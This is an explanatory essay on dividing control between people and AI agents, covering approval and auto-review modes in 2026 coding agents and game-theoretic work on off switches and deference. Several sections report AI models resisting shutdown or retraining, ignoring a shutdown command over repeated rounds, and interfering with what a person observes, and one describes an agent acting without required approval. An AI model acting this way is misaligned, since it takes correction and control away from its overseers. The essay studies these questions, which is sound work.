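# Who should hold control in human-AI teams: private knowledge, deference and the value of asking for confirmation

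## What does it mean to hold control in a human-AI team?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that work on the same task and can each affect how it turns out. Control is the power to decide which action the team takes at a given moment. Who holds it became a practical question with AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. They edit files, run commands and send email on a person's behalf, so somebody has to decide which of those steps need the person's approval.

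Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software, to free up space on her company's server. The agent has read the whole codebase, which she has not, and has found a folder of old invoices that the software no longer uses. She knows that an auditor is coming in March and will want those invoices, but the agent can't learn this from the code.

The agent can act by deleting the folder. It can ask a clarifying question, which means asking what she wants before choosing an action. For example, it could ask whether she needs any records from before 2024. It can make an approval request by naming the deletion and waiting for a yes or no. Or it can stop and leave the folder where it is. Confirmation is the general term for clarifying questions, approval requests and checks of work done so far.

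The developer can trust the agent and let it run, or review what it proposes. She can override it by replacing the action it chose with another, and an agent that refuses her command overrides her in the same sense. She can also take over and do the clean-up by hand. The agent defers to her if it could delete the folder but leaves the decision to her. Delegation means handing over a whole class of decisions in advance, as when she tells the agent that it may remove anything nobody has opened for a year.

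### Knowledge, payoffs and beliefs

Private information is what one side knows and the other cannot observe directly. The developer's private information is the auditor's visit, and the agent's is that the software no longer uses the folder.

Suppose deleting the folder gains 10 points if nobody needs it and loses 100 if somebody does, while leaving it alone gains nothing. Suppose also that the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody needs it. The expected payoff of deleting, which is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. This is more than zero, so the agent should delete the folder given this belief. If it thought the chance was above one in eleven, about 9%, it should leave the folder alone.

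Belief updating means calculating how new evidence changes such a probability. Suppose the agent checks a log and sees that someone opened the folder last month. Suppose also that out of 1,000 old folders like this one, somebody needs 50 (the 5% from before), and people opened 30 of those 50 last month. People also opened 95 of the 950 folders that nobody needs. That makes 125 recently opened folders, of which 30, or 24%, are needed. The expected payoff of deleting is now 0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 100 = −16.4, so the agent should no longer delete on its own judgement.

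The developer knows about the auditor, so she would have put the payoff of deleting at −100 from the start. The agent put it at 4.5 before it read the log. They would have reached opposite conclusions from the same scoring table. With a shared payoff, both receive the same score for any given outcome, so they can disagree only because they know different things. If she had mentioned the auditor, they would have agreed. The assumption of a shared payoff may not hold, however. An agent whose training rewarded it for every folder it removed would still favour deletion after hearing about the audit.

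The agent can also have private information, which can be a reason not to leave every decision to the person. She might refuse to let the agent delete a folder called "backup" that it has opened and found empty. If she made every decision, the invoices would be protected, but useless folders like this one would be kept.

Asking would also take her time. The asking cost is the time, attention and delay that one request uses up, measured in the same units as the payoff, say 1 point for the interruption. The oversight cost is the further effort she spends examining and correcting the action once the agent has asked, perhaps 3 more points if she has to open the folder and read through it. The benefit to weigh against these costs is the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. A request can also inform her. If the agent asks only when it has found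 something odd, she can rightly treat the request as evidence about the action, which makes it a credible request.

Control can shift between the human and the agent from step to step. In one afternoon, the developer sets the goal, the agent picks the files to read, she decides whether to delete the invoices, the agent chooses the command that compresses the log files, and she stops the agent when it starts on the wrong server. If she reviews the deletion and approves it, she holds control over that step, even though the agent runs the command. If approval fatigue (the decline in people's care as review requests accumulate) leads her to approve everything by the fortieth request of the day, the agent holds control in practice, although she still holds it formally.

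### Fixed levels of automation

The older answer was to place each machine on a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Around the middle, the computer acts if the person approves; one level up, the person has a limited time to veto the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that a system can be high on the scale for gathering information and low on it for choosing what to do. Such scales are still used. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification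 Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of companies' in-house agents, adopts those five levels and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones.

The scale doesn't account for who knows what. *Human control of AI systems* describes it as allocating tasks by the machine's technical capabilities. At an "approver" level, the agent asks before deleting both the invoices, where the developer has the decisive fact, and the empty backup folder, where the agent has it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities, but this doesn't determine which decisions belong at which level.

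### How products divide control in 2026

In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks the user before each action. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user can apply what she knows at each step, but each request also interrupts her.

Standing rules let people make decisions in advance. A Claude Code user can allow a kind of action, deny it, or have the program always ask. The program enforces these rules, not the model, so an instruction typed into the conversation may change what the agent attempts but not what it is allowed to do. But a rule is only as good as its author's guess about future cases. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable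 minority of people using the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so a rule like that allows nearly anything.

Permission rules that users write themselves may protect them less than one would expect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with per-action approval and automated review by having 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, according to the account in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). These rules also don't always spare users the decision, since an "ask" rule still requires them to decide on each action it covers when it comes up.

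In the newest arrangement, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks actions before they run. It blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unrecognised infrastructure, or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. Standing "deny" and "ask" rules still hold, because the program applies them before the classifier checks an action. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and the user can choose whether she or a reviewing agent handles eligible requests to go beyond it.

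Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much interruption this removes with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have put the other 720 to the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked. These counts measure how rarely the reviewer interrupts, not how often it is right. On test cases that OpenAI constructed, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It does not review what the agent does within the sandbox.

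In the case of the developer and her invoices, a reviewer can weigh the deletion against her request, the state of the server and a security policy, but not against an audit she never mentioned. It may still block the deletion because nobody could undo it, but that general caution would cover her case only by luck. A clarifying question would have brought out the audit. However, auto mode, the setting that interrupts her least, nudges Claude to keep working without asking such questions unless the user's prompt or a stored set of instructions explicitly relies on them. This closes off one of the ways her knowledge reaches the agent.

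Products also differ in how a person can respond to an agent's request. She may only be able to confirm or refuse the action, or she may be able to change it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers developers both a plain user confirmation and a "return of control", in which the person can alter the details of the action or add context before it goes ahead. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads and proposes but does not edit the source code. The user can approve the plan, rewrite it in a text editor, or send the agent back with instructions about what to change. These options matter because a plain refusal gives the agent little information. If the user answers "no" to the deletion, she saves the invoices, but the agent learns almost nothing and may propose the same thing for next year's folder. If she answers "Delete everything except what the auditor needs", the agent learns that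 the auditor needs some of the files.

### Michael and Roesner's survey

How well do these arrangements give users the control they think they have? Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions, sorting them by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it catches violations. They also tested five commercial agents from two companies: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. For each, they set up a clean account, granted a few permissions where the product had any, gave the agent tasks, then revoked the permissions and checked whether the revocation had worked.

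Of the 21 proposals, 12 try to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 base their policies on formal methods, and 12 rely on fixed code or the user, rather than an AI model's judgement, to detect violations. None fully achieves all three. To reduce the work, six proposals let the user write her policy in ordinary language, and five predict a policy from context, such as her request and the state of the task, without asking her for one. A predicted policy can draw only on information the system already has, so it would leave out the auditor. Only six proposals clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later.

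The commercial agents did better on that last point, with lapses. A user who gave Claude Cowork access to a folder could not revoke it within that session, and an old session still had access when she reopened it. Otherwise, Michael and Roesner found that the products tended toward two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to give approval in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail freely. Where the products did not rely on prompts, they tended to use automated review that users could hardly see or control. This review was more transparent in Codex, which has a visible switch for it that is off by default, but the switch applies to every tool in the session at once.

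In their most awkward finding, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set draft creation to "Needs approval". According to the browser's log, the system had marked the step as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little damage, but the user had every reason to believe that the decision was hers when it was not. The only way to be sure of preventing this was to cut off the tool entirely.

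The sample is small, and the researchers could observe the products only from outside, over a few weeks in early summer. The products have also kept changing. Claude Code was not one of the five that Michael and Roesner tested, but they cite its auto mode as another case of the same forced choice. In recent versions, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so unless a developer changes the settings, these sessions start with a second model reviewing the agent's actions in her place.

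## Why would a helpful AI let a person decide?

In the products described so far, users keep control because a program blocks the agent or a designer added an approval prompt. An agent might also leave a decision to the user because doing so serves its own goal. This matters most when the decision is whether to switch the agent off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent shutdown, whatever the goal is, because it can't achieve anything once it is off.

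*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI with a reason not to disable its off switch. Its only goal is to produce what the person values, and it is unsure what that is. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In this model, the AI is corrigible because of its goal and its uncertainty, without a separate rule requiring it to obey.

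### The Off-Switch Game

The AI is considering a single action. Let U be the value of that action to the person. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability for each value that U might take. The AI moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields U. Disabling the off switch and going ahead counts as acting.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by telling her what it would like to do and waiting. If she allows the action, the result is U, and if she switches the AI off, the result is 0.

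The payoff is shared, so the AI's best option is the one that is best for the person on average. Acting is worth E[U], the expected value of U. If the AI defers, a rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The payoff is then max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Deferring can't be worse than the alternatives. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as theirs. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the AI's other two options, is

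E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the AI thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action when U is −10. The gain of 4 is the expected loss she prevents. For the developer's old invoices, where acting was worth 4.5, deferring is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

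Her answer is useful only because it depends on U. If she flipped a coin, deferring in the first example would be worth 1, and the AI would do better to act, which is worth 2. The AI treats a person pressing the switch differently from a random power cut because her press is evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

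The AI's incentive to defer depends just as much on its own uncertainty. If it were certain that U was +10, it would gain nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and it would lose by deferring to anyone who might wrongly stop it. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the AI's uncertainty, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

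### Learning what the person wants

The game is a special case of a model from earlier the same year. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what a person wants from how she behaves. In its usual form, the AI watches her act as if she were alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game for two players. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it depends on, so she has a reason to teach the AI and it has a reason to learn from her.

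In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a good teacher sometimes does the task slightly worse than she could.

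In the Off-Switch Game, the person can teach the AI only by allowing its action or stopping it. Later papers call models of this kind assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method that solves a complex one, in which an AI helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing the design beforehand. Researchers had long dismissed assistance games as impractical outside toy problems. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to language-model assistants that ask clarifying questions.

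### When the person makes mistakes

The proof relies on a person who always makes the right choice. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong one with probability e. In the example, she now allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 2, so deferring is better only while e is below 0.4.

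That leaves plenty of room for error, but only because the AI was so unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example with hardly any room. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, and it considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to someone who never errs is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more. If the AI puts the chance of a misleading answer above about 1.2%, it should book without asking. An answer could mislead because the AI misheard the person, or because she was lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

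In all three cases, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] − e × E[|U|], where |U| is the size of U regardless of its sign.

| Decision | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −10, at 60% and 40% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| Deleting the invoices | 4.5 | 9.5 | about 34% |
| Booking the hotel | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

Neth accepts that an AI with a reasonable prior (the beliefs it starts from) is right to ignore an unreliable person when it has good grounds for confidence. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and that may be just as hard. An AI with a strange prior could be confident enough to carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange without asking.

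People's error rates also vary. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the person's reliability differ between good and bad actions, and allowed the AI to hold any belief about U. The AI's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person judges correctly in each case. A developer with approval fatigue who approves everything is always right about good deletions and always wrong about bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points, the same as acting without asking, so the request takes up her time without improving the result.

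Wängberg and colleagues model a person's mistake as a brief reversal of her preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this is counterintuitive and that the AI in that model never learns her preferences. In their own model, the AI learns from her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and she chooses almost at random when two options are nearly equal. They too find that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

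Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a similar kind of error, in which the person is most likely to slip when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here S is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises as U rises, and C is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is unsure and her choices depend strongly on what is good for her. The second is the loss the AI would expect if her interventions were unrelated to U. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler's choices depend very little on what is good for the child.

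### The case against blind obedience

An off switch gives the person a veto over one action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person gives an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot estimates them from her past orders and picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

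The ideal robot does better on average than one that always obeys, unless the person never gives a wrong order. It can learn what she cares about from many orders, and then recognise one that doesn't fit. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage over blind obedience grew as it learned, while its obedience fell, until it followed only the right orders. With a more error-prone person, the advantage ended up larger but took longer to appear, because her orders were poorer evidence of what she cared about.

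These results hold when the robot knows which features could matter to her. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features from its model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Similarly, an agent that knows about disk space and software but nothing about legal records could explain the developer's order to keep the invoices only as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did far less harm. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still learned the right weights in the end.

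The researchers also tested a safeguard. The robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how many its model could explain. If there were too few, it kept obeying. This improved its results when the model was missing features and did no harm in the long run when it wasn't. They advised developers to aim eventually for robots that judge which orders to follow, but to "err on the side of obedience" until the models are better. That seems right to me now too, since nobody has a complete list of what users care about.

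### When the AI has the wrong goal or beliefs

Besides missing a feature, the AI's model can contain a programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. She knows which case she is in. The AI scores these outcomes correctly 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it score the −50 outcome as +54, so it prefers the risky action whatever she orders. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers her average result by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, she is better off without the AI.

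An off switch doesn't help if a faulty AI decides whether to obey it, because the AI expects a higher reward from continuing. Learning more about what the person wants doesn't help either, because the AI would still score the outcome wrongly. The theorems about deference assume that the AI has correct beliefs about the reward, which this AI does not.

Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one. This is worth 1 point when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the AI can avoid reaching the point where she could press the shutdown button. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it works properly. If the reward only makes up for what the AI loses by shutting down, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the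 button is enough to make the AI avoid it.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and that the AI has no incentive to remove. Claude Code's "deny" rules, which the model can't overrule, have part of this advantage.

The sign error is a simple way to break the shared payoff, but training could break it too. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an AI with a partly learned goal often has a reason to resist further training, because most goals are more likely to be achieved if the AI keeps pursuing them. Such an AI might understand that the person wants to correct it, but its uncertainty about her wishes would give it no reason to cooperate, because it isn't trying to fulfil them.

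Even with the right goal, an AI can become too confident for a person to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. Her shape requires her to put the next block at the side, while the other allows her to put it at the side or on top. The robot interprets her moves as if she were building alone. If it initially assigns probability b to her actual shape, seeing her place a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is still below one half when b is below one third. In that case, the robot builds the wrong shape, and no move of hers can prevent it.

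The robot can fix this by assuming that she chooses her moves knowing it will interpret them. She could have placed the block on top to show that she wanted the other shape, so when she places it at the side, the robot can infer that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in one step for tasks where person and robot can independently match each goal to a distinct action. Many everyday requests won't meet that condition, and a user who isn't trying to send signals could confuse a robot that looks for them.

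### Repeated decisions and costly answers

The original game also ends after one decision, and asking the person carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes these assumptions and finds that each change creates a new difficulty.

The first example is a game of 100 rounds. The AI can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1, but it doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut off. If there were only one round, it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for now, and propose the other action next. So it ignores the shutdown command, even though it wants exactly what she wants. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this by letting her reject one proposal without ending the game. If she still says "off", the AI can infer that nothing else is worth trying. Users of coding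 agents benefit in a similar way when they can amend a plan instead of only refusing it.

Over many rounds, though, the AI may propose long plans, which people judge less well than single actions. An AI that accounts for this has more reason to discount their answers. It could propose small steps that are easier to judge, but the number of requests would then grow with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion, which would make it safe but practically useless.

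If getting an answer has a downside, the AI should ask only when the expected gain outweighs it. In the invoice example, asking and oversight together subtract 4 points. Deferring on the deletion still scores 1 point more than acting, but asking about a harmless temporary file would not score more than acting. So even an ideal assistant will sometimes act without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is the behaviour the Off-Switch Game was meant to rule out.

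Freedman and Gleave don't think this makes the approach hopeless. Their disobedient AIs usually paused or chose a cautious action, and were unlikely to carry out the action the person had just rejected. The researchers suggest studying this "near-corrigible" behaviour in its own right. It may be good enough for an office agent, provided the agent's confidence is well founded, but it is less reassuring for actions that nobody can undo.

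All these versions assume that the person knows whatever the AI knows about the action. She may misjudge the action's value, but the AI has no private facts that would change her answer. The developer, however, doesn't know everything the agent knows, because only the agent has read the code. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an AI should then sometimes act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking her takes no time or effort.

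## Who should decide when each side knows something the other does not?

The developer knows about the audit and the agent knows what the software uses, so neither alone can tell whether deleting a folder is a good idea. The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game models a team in this position. The person and the AI each observe something about a randomly chosen situation, perhaps incompletely or with errors, and neither sees what the other observed. The moves and the shared payoff are the same as in the original Off-Switch Game, where the AI can act, switch itself off or ask.

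As in the original game, asking carries no penalty and there is only one round. Both sides know the probability of each possible situation and the payoff from acting in it. In the basic version, a request has no text, so the person learns that the AI is asking but not what it has found.

A policy lists what one side does after each observation it might make. Garber and colleagues look for the best joint policy, the pair of policies with the highest average payoff. This is the plan the person and the AI would choose together before either had observed anything.

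### When one side's knowledge adds nothing

Suppose the developer has written a report on the server and the agent has read only a summary of it. The agent's observation is then redundant, meaning it adds nothing to what the developer already knows about the situation, and the team loses nothing if the AI always asks. If the person's observation is redundant instead, the team loses nothing if the AI never asks.

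The proof for the first case starts by giving the AI the full report as well, which can't lower the best possible payoff. The developer knows everything the AI knows, so she can make any decision it would have made, and always asking her is therefore among the best policies. An AI that always asks makes no use of what it has read, so the same policy earns just as much when the AI has only the summary.

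The report may be incomplete. Whoever decides needs to know at least as much as the other side, but doesn't need to know the full situation. The original Off-Switch Game is a special case because the person knew the value of the action and the AI had nothing to add.

### The File Deletion Game

When both sides have something to add, neither "always ask" nor "never ask" need be best. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of deletion code that works on only one of them. Legacy code works on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0, and only the AI knows which kind it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

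| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a 1.0 system. Legacy code on 2.0 fails without doing much damage. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The team earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

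If the AI never asks, it runs legacy code, which is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code is worth (−5 + 5)/2 = 0 on average, so running it is no better than leaving it alone. The team therefore earns 1/2 on average.

The best joint policy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. When asked, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, so the team earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The improvement over always asking comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which she would have refused for fear of a crash.

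Under this policy, the AI still runs legacy code on 2.0 systems, a mistake that either side could have prevented by speaking up. If the two pooled what they know, they would run the code only where it works and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Asking is free in the paper, but the example is easy to extend. Suppose each request has an asking cost of c points:

| Policy | Average payoff | Payoff with asking cost c |
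|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always ask, without naming the code | 1 | 1 − c |
| Run legacy code, ask about modern code | 7/4 | 7/4 − c/2 |
| Always ask, and name the code | 2 | 2 − c |

Selective asking makes a request only half the time, and it beats never asking as long as c is below 2.5. Modern code is worth nothing on average without her answer and 5 points half the time with it, so one request about it is worth 2.5 points. Always asking without naming the code beats never asking only while c is below 0.5. Naming the code in every request beats selective asking only while c is below 0.5, because a request about legacy code saves at most the 1 point lost on a 2.0 system.

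### Better information can mean fewer requests

Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff of the best joint policy, because that side can always ignore the information and act as it did before.

It would be natural to expect that a better-informed person should also get more of the decisions. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant of the same game. There are now three versions of the system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

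| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she knows only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. Then the AI should always ask. She agrees if it is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the team earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she looks up the full version number. Although she knows more than before, the AI should ask her half as often, running type A code without asking and asking only about type B. She refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, which earns (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

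This is because she can now refuse on 1.0 alone. Type A code works on 1.0, so asking her about it could only lead her to stop something useful. If the AI asked about both types, the team would earn 7/6.

Restricting what the AI knows can also backfire. In another example, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. When there are few, some or many bugs, trying is worth 2, 3 or 4 points respectively to a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 points to an expert. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the three amounts of bugs are equally likely. Only the programmer knows her skill.

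An assistant that can tell the three amounts apart should ask when there are few or some bugs and go ahead when there are many. When asked, novices agree and experts refuse, so the assistant makes exactly the fixes worth making, for an average of 11/6. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" should ask only when there are few bugs. It then asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average falls to 5/3. If it asked every time, experts would always refuse, even when there were many bugs and the fix would have helped them.

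Both results arise in the same way. A joint policy determines the situations in which the action goes ahead. The team wants to pick exactly the good ones, but it can only separate situations that at least one side can tell apart. New information allows new selections, and the best of these may need more or fewer requests than the old policy. There is no mathematical reason to expect one rather than the other.

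"More information" also needs a careful definition. Suppose the person and the AI each see a number, 1 or 2, and acting gains 2 points if the numbers differ and loses 1 if they match. The best they can average is 3/4 of a point. If the person is instead told only whether the numbers match, and the AI sees nothing, they average 1 point. Neither knows the numbers any longer, but the person now knows the one fact that matters, which depends on both observations. The theorem that information never hurts covers noise added to each side's observation separately, and doesn't apply to a summary that combines both.

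### What messages change

The File Deletion Game depends on a request that can't mention the code, but most real agents can describe what they found. Garber and colleagues therefore add a round of free messages before anyone acts.

If the AI can report its whole observation, the person knows everything the AI knows, so the AI can always leave the decision to her at no loss. If she can report everything she knows, the AI never needs to ask. In the File Deletion Game, one word is enough. The team earns the full 2 points if either the AI says "modern" or the person says "2.0".

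The effects of a limited channel are less predictable. In the example below, the AI has one of three scripts and the person has one of four servers, all equally likely. The example simplifies a construction from the paper and changes two payoffs from −1 to −0.75, because always asking ties for the best policy under the original payoffs.

| Her server | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
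| A | +5 | −10 | −0.75 |
| B | −10 | +5 | −0.75 |
| C | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| D | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the AI should always ask. She agrees only on server D, which gives an average of 30/12 = 2.5. If the AI can attach one of two labels to each request, its best policy is to use one label for script 1 and the other for script 2, and to run script 3 without asking. She can then agree to script 1 on servers A and D and to script 2 on B and D, which raises the average to about 3.29. If the AI also asked about script 3, that script would have to share a label with another, and the average would fall slightly, to 3.27. With three labels, the AI can identify every script, so it can always ask again, and the average rises to about 3.42.

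In the paper's version, the equivalent of script 3 can be arbitrarily common, so one extra label can change the AI from always asking to almost never asking.

Messages from the person can instead make the AI ask more often. In another example, the AI asks in 20% of cases when she can't send it anything. When she can send a single yes-or-no signal beforehand, it asks in 40%, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.3. Her signal makes it worth considering some actions that the AI would otherwise have to rule out. A designer who removed her signal to make the AI ask more would halve the number of requests and lower the payoff.

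### A person who doesn't ask why she is being asked

The best joint policy can require the person to draw conclusions from being asked. If the AI asks only about modern code, she can infer from the request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also study a person who ignores this and judges the action by what she already knew. They consider her the more realistic case because, in experiments on strategic games, people who can't coordinate in advance tend to reason only one or two steps about each other.

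In the File Deletion Game, it makes no difference whether the person infers from the AI's request which code it has. She would refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0 either way, so selective asking still earns 7/4. The drop in requests in the examples with the version number and the bugs doesn't depend on such inferences either.

But for her, more information can lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely facts on her side and two on the AI's:

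| What is true on her side | AI finds X | AI finds Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell only whether she is in case 3, she agrees in the other two cases, because the average over those two rows is positive. The AI can rely on this, so it asks when it finds X and switches itself off when it finds Y. The team then earns (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

If she can tell all three cases apart, she refuses in case 2, because (2 − 3)/2 is negative, and this rules out the best outcome in the table. The AI then does best by always asking, which earns the team only 1/3. If she had realised that the AI asks only when it finds X, she would have agreed in case 2 and the team would still have earned 1/2.

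An AI pursuing the best outcome for such a person could have a reason to keep her less informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person observes, even when she plays optimally. They also show that the assistant can have a reason to interfere when the person is more likely to pick better options but doesn't always pick the best. So it matters what an agent chooses to leave out of a request, as well as when it makes one.

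Real users probably neither ignore the request nor interpret it perfectly. In a related experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. The experiment measured trust in an AI's answers rather than what people infer from being asked, so it is only a rough guide to how much a designer can rely on those inferences.

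### Finding the best joint policy

The examples are small enough to solve by hand, but the general problem is hard. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns a known hard problem into an off-switch game. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the game, the person and the AI each see one randomly chosen point. Acting is good for them if their points are linked and disastrous if they have both seen the same point. The AI therefore needs a list of points at which it asks, and the person needs a list of points at which she agrees, with no point on both. The pair does better the more links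 there are between the two lists, so the best joint policy would also solve the network problem.

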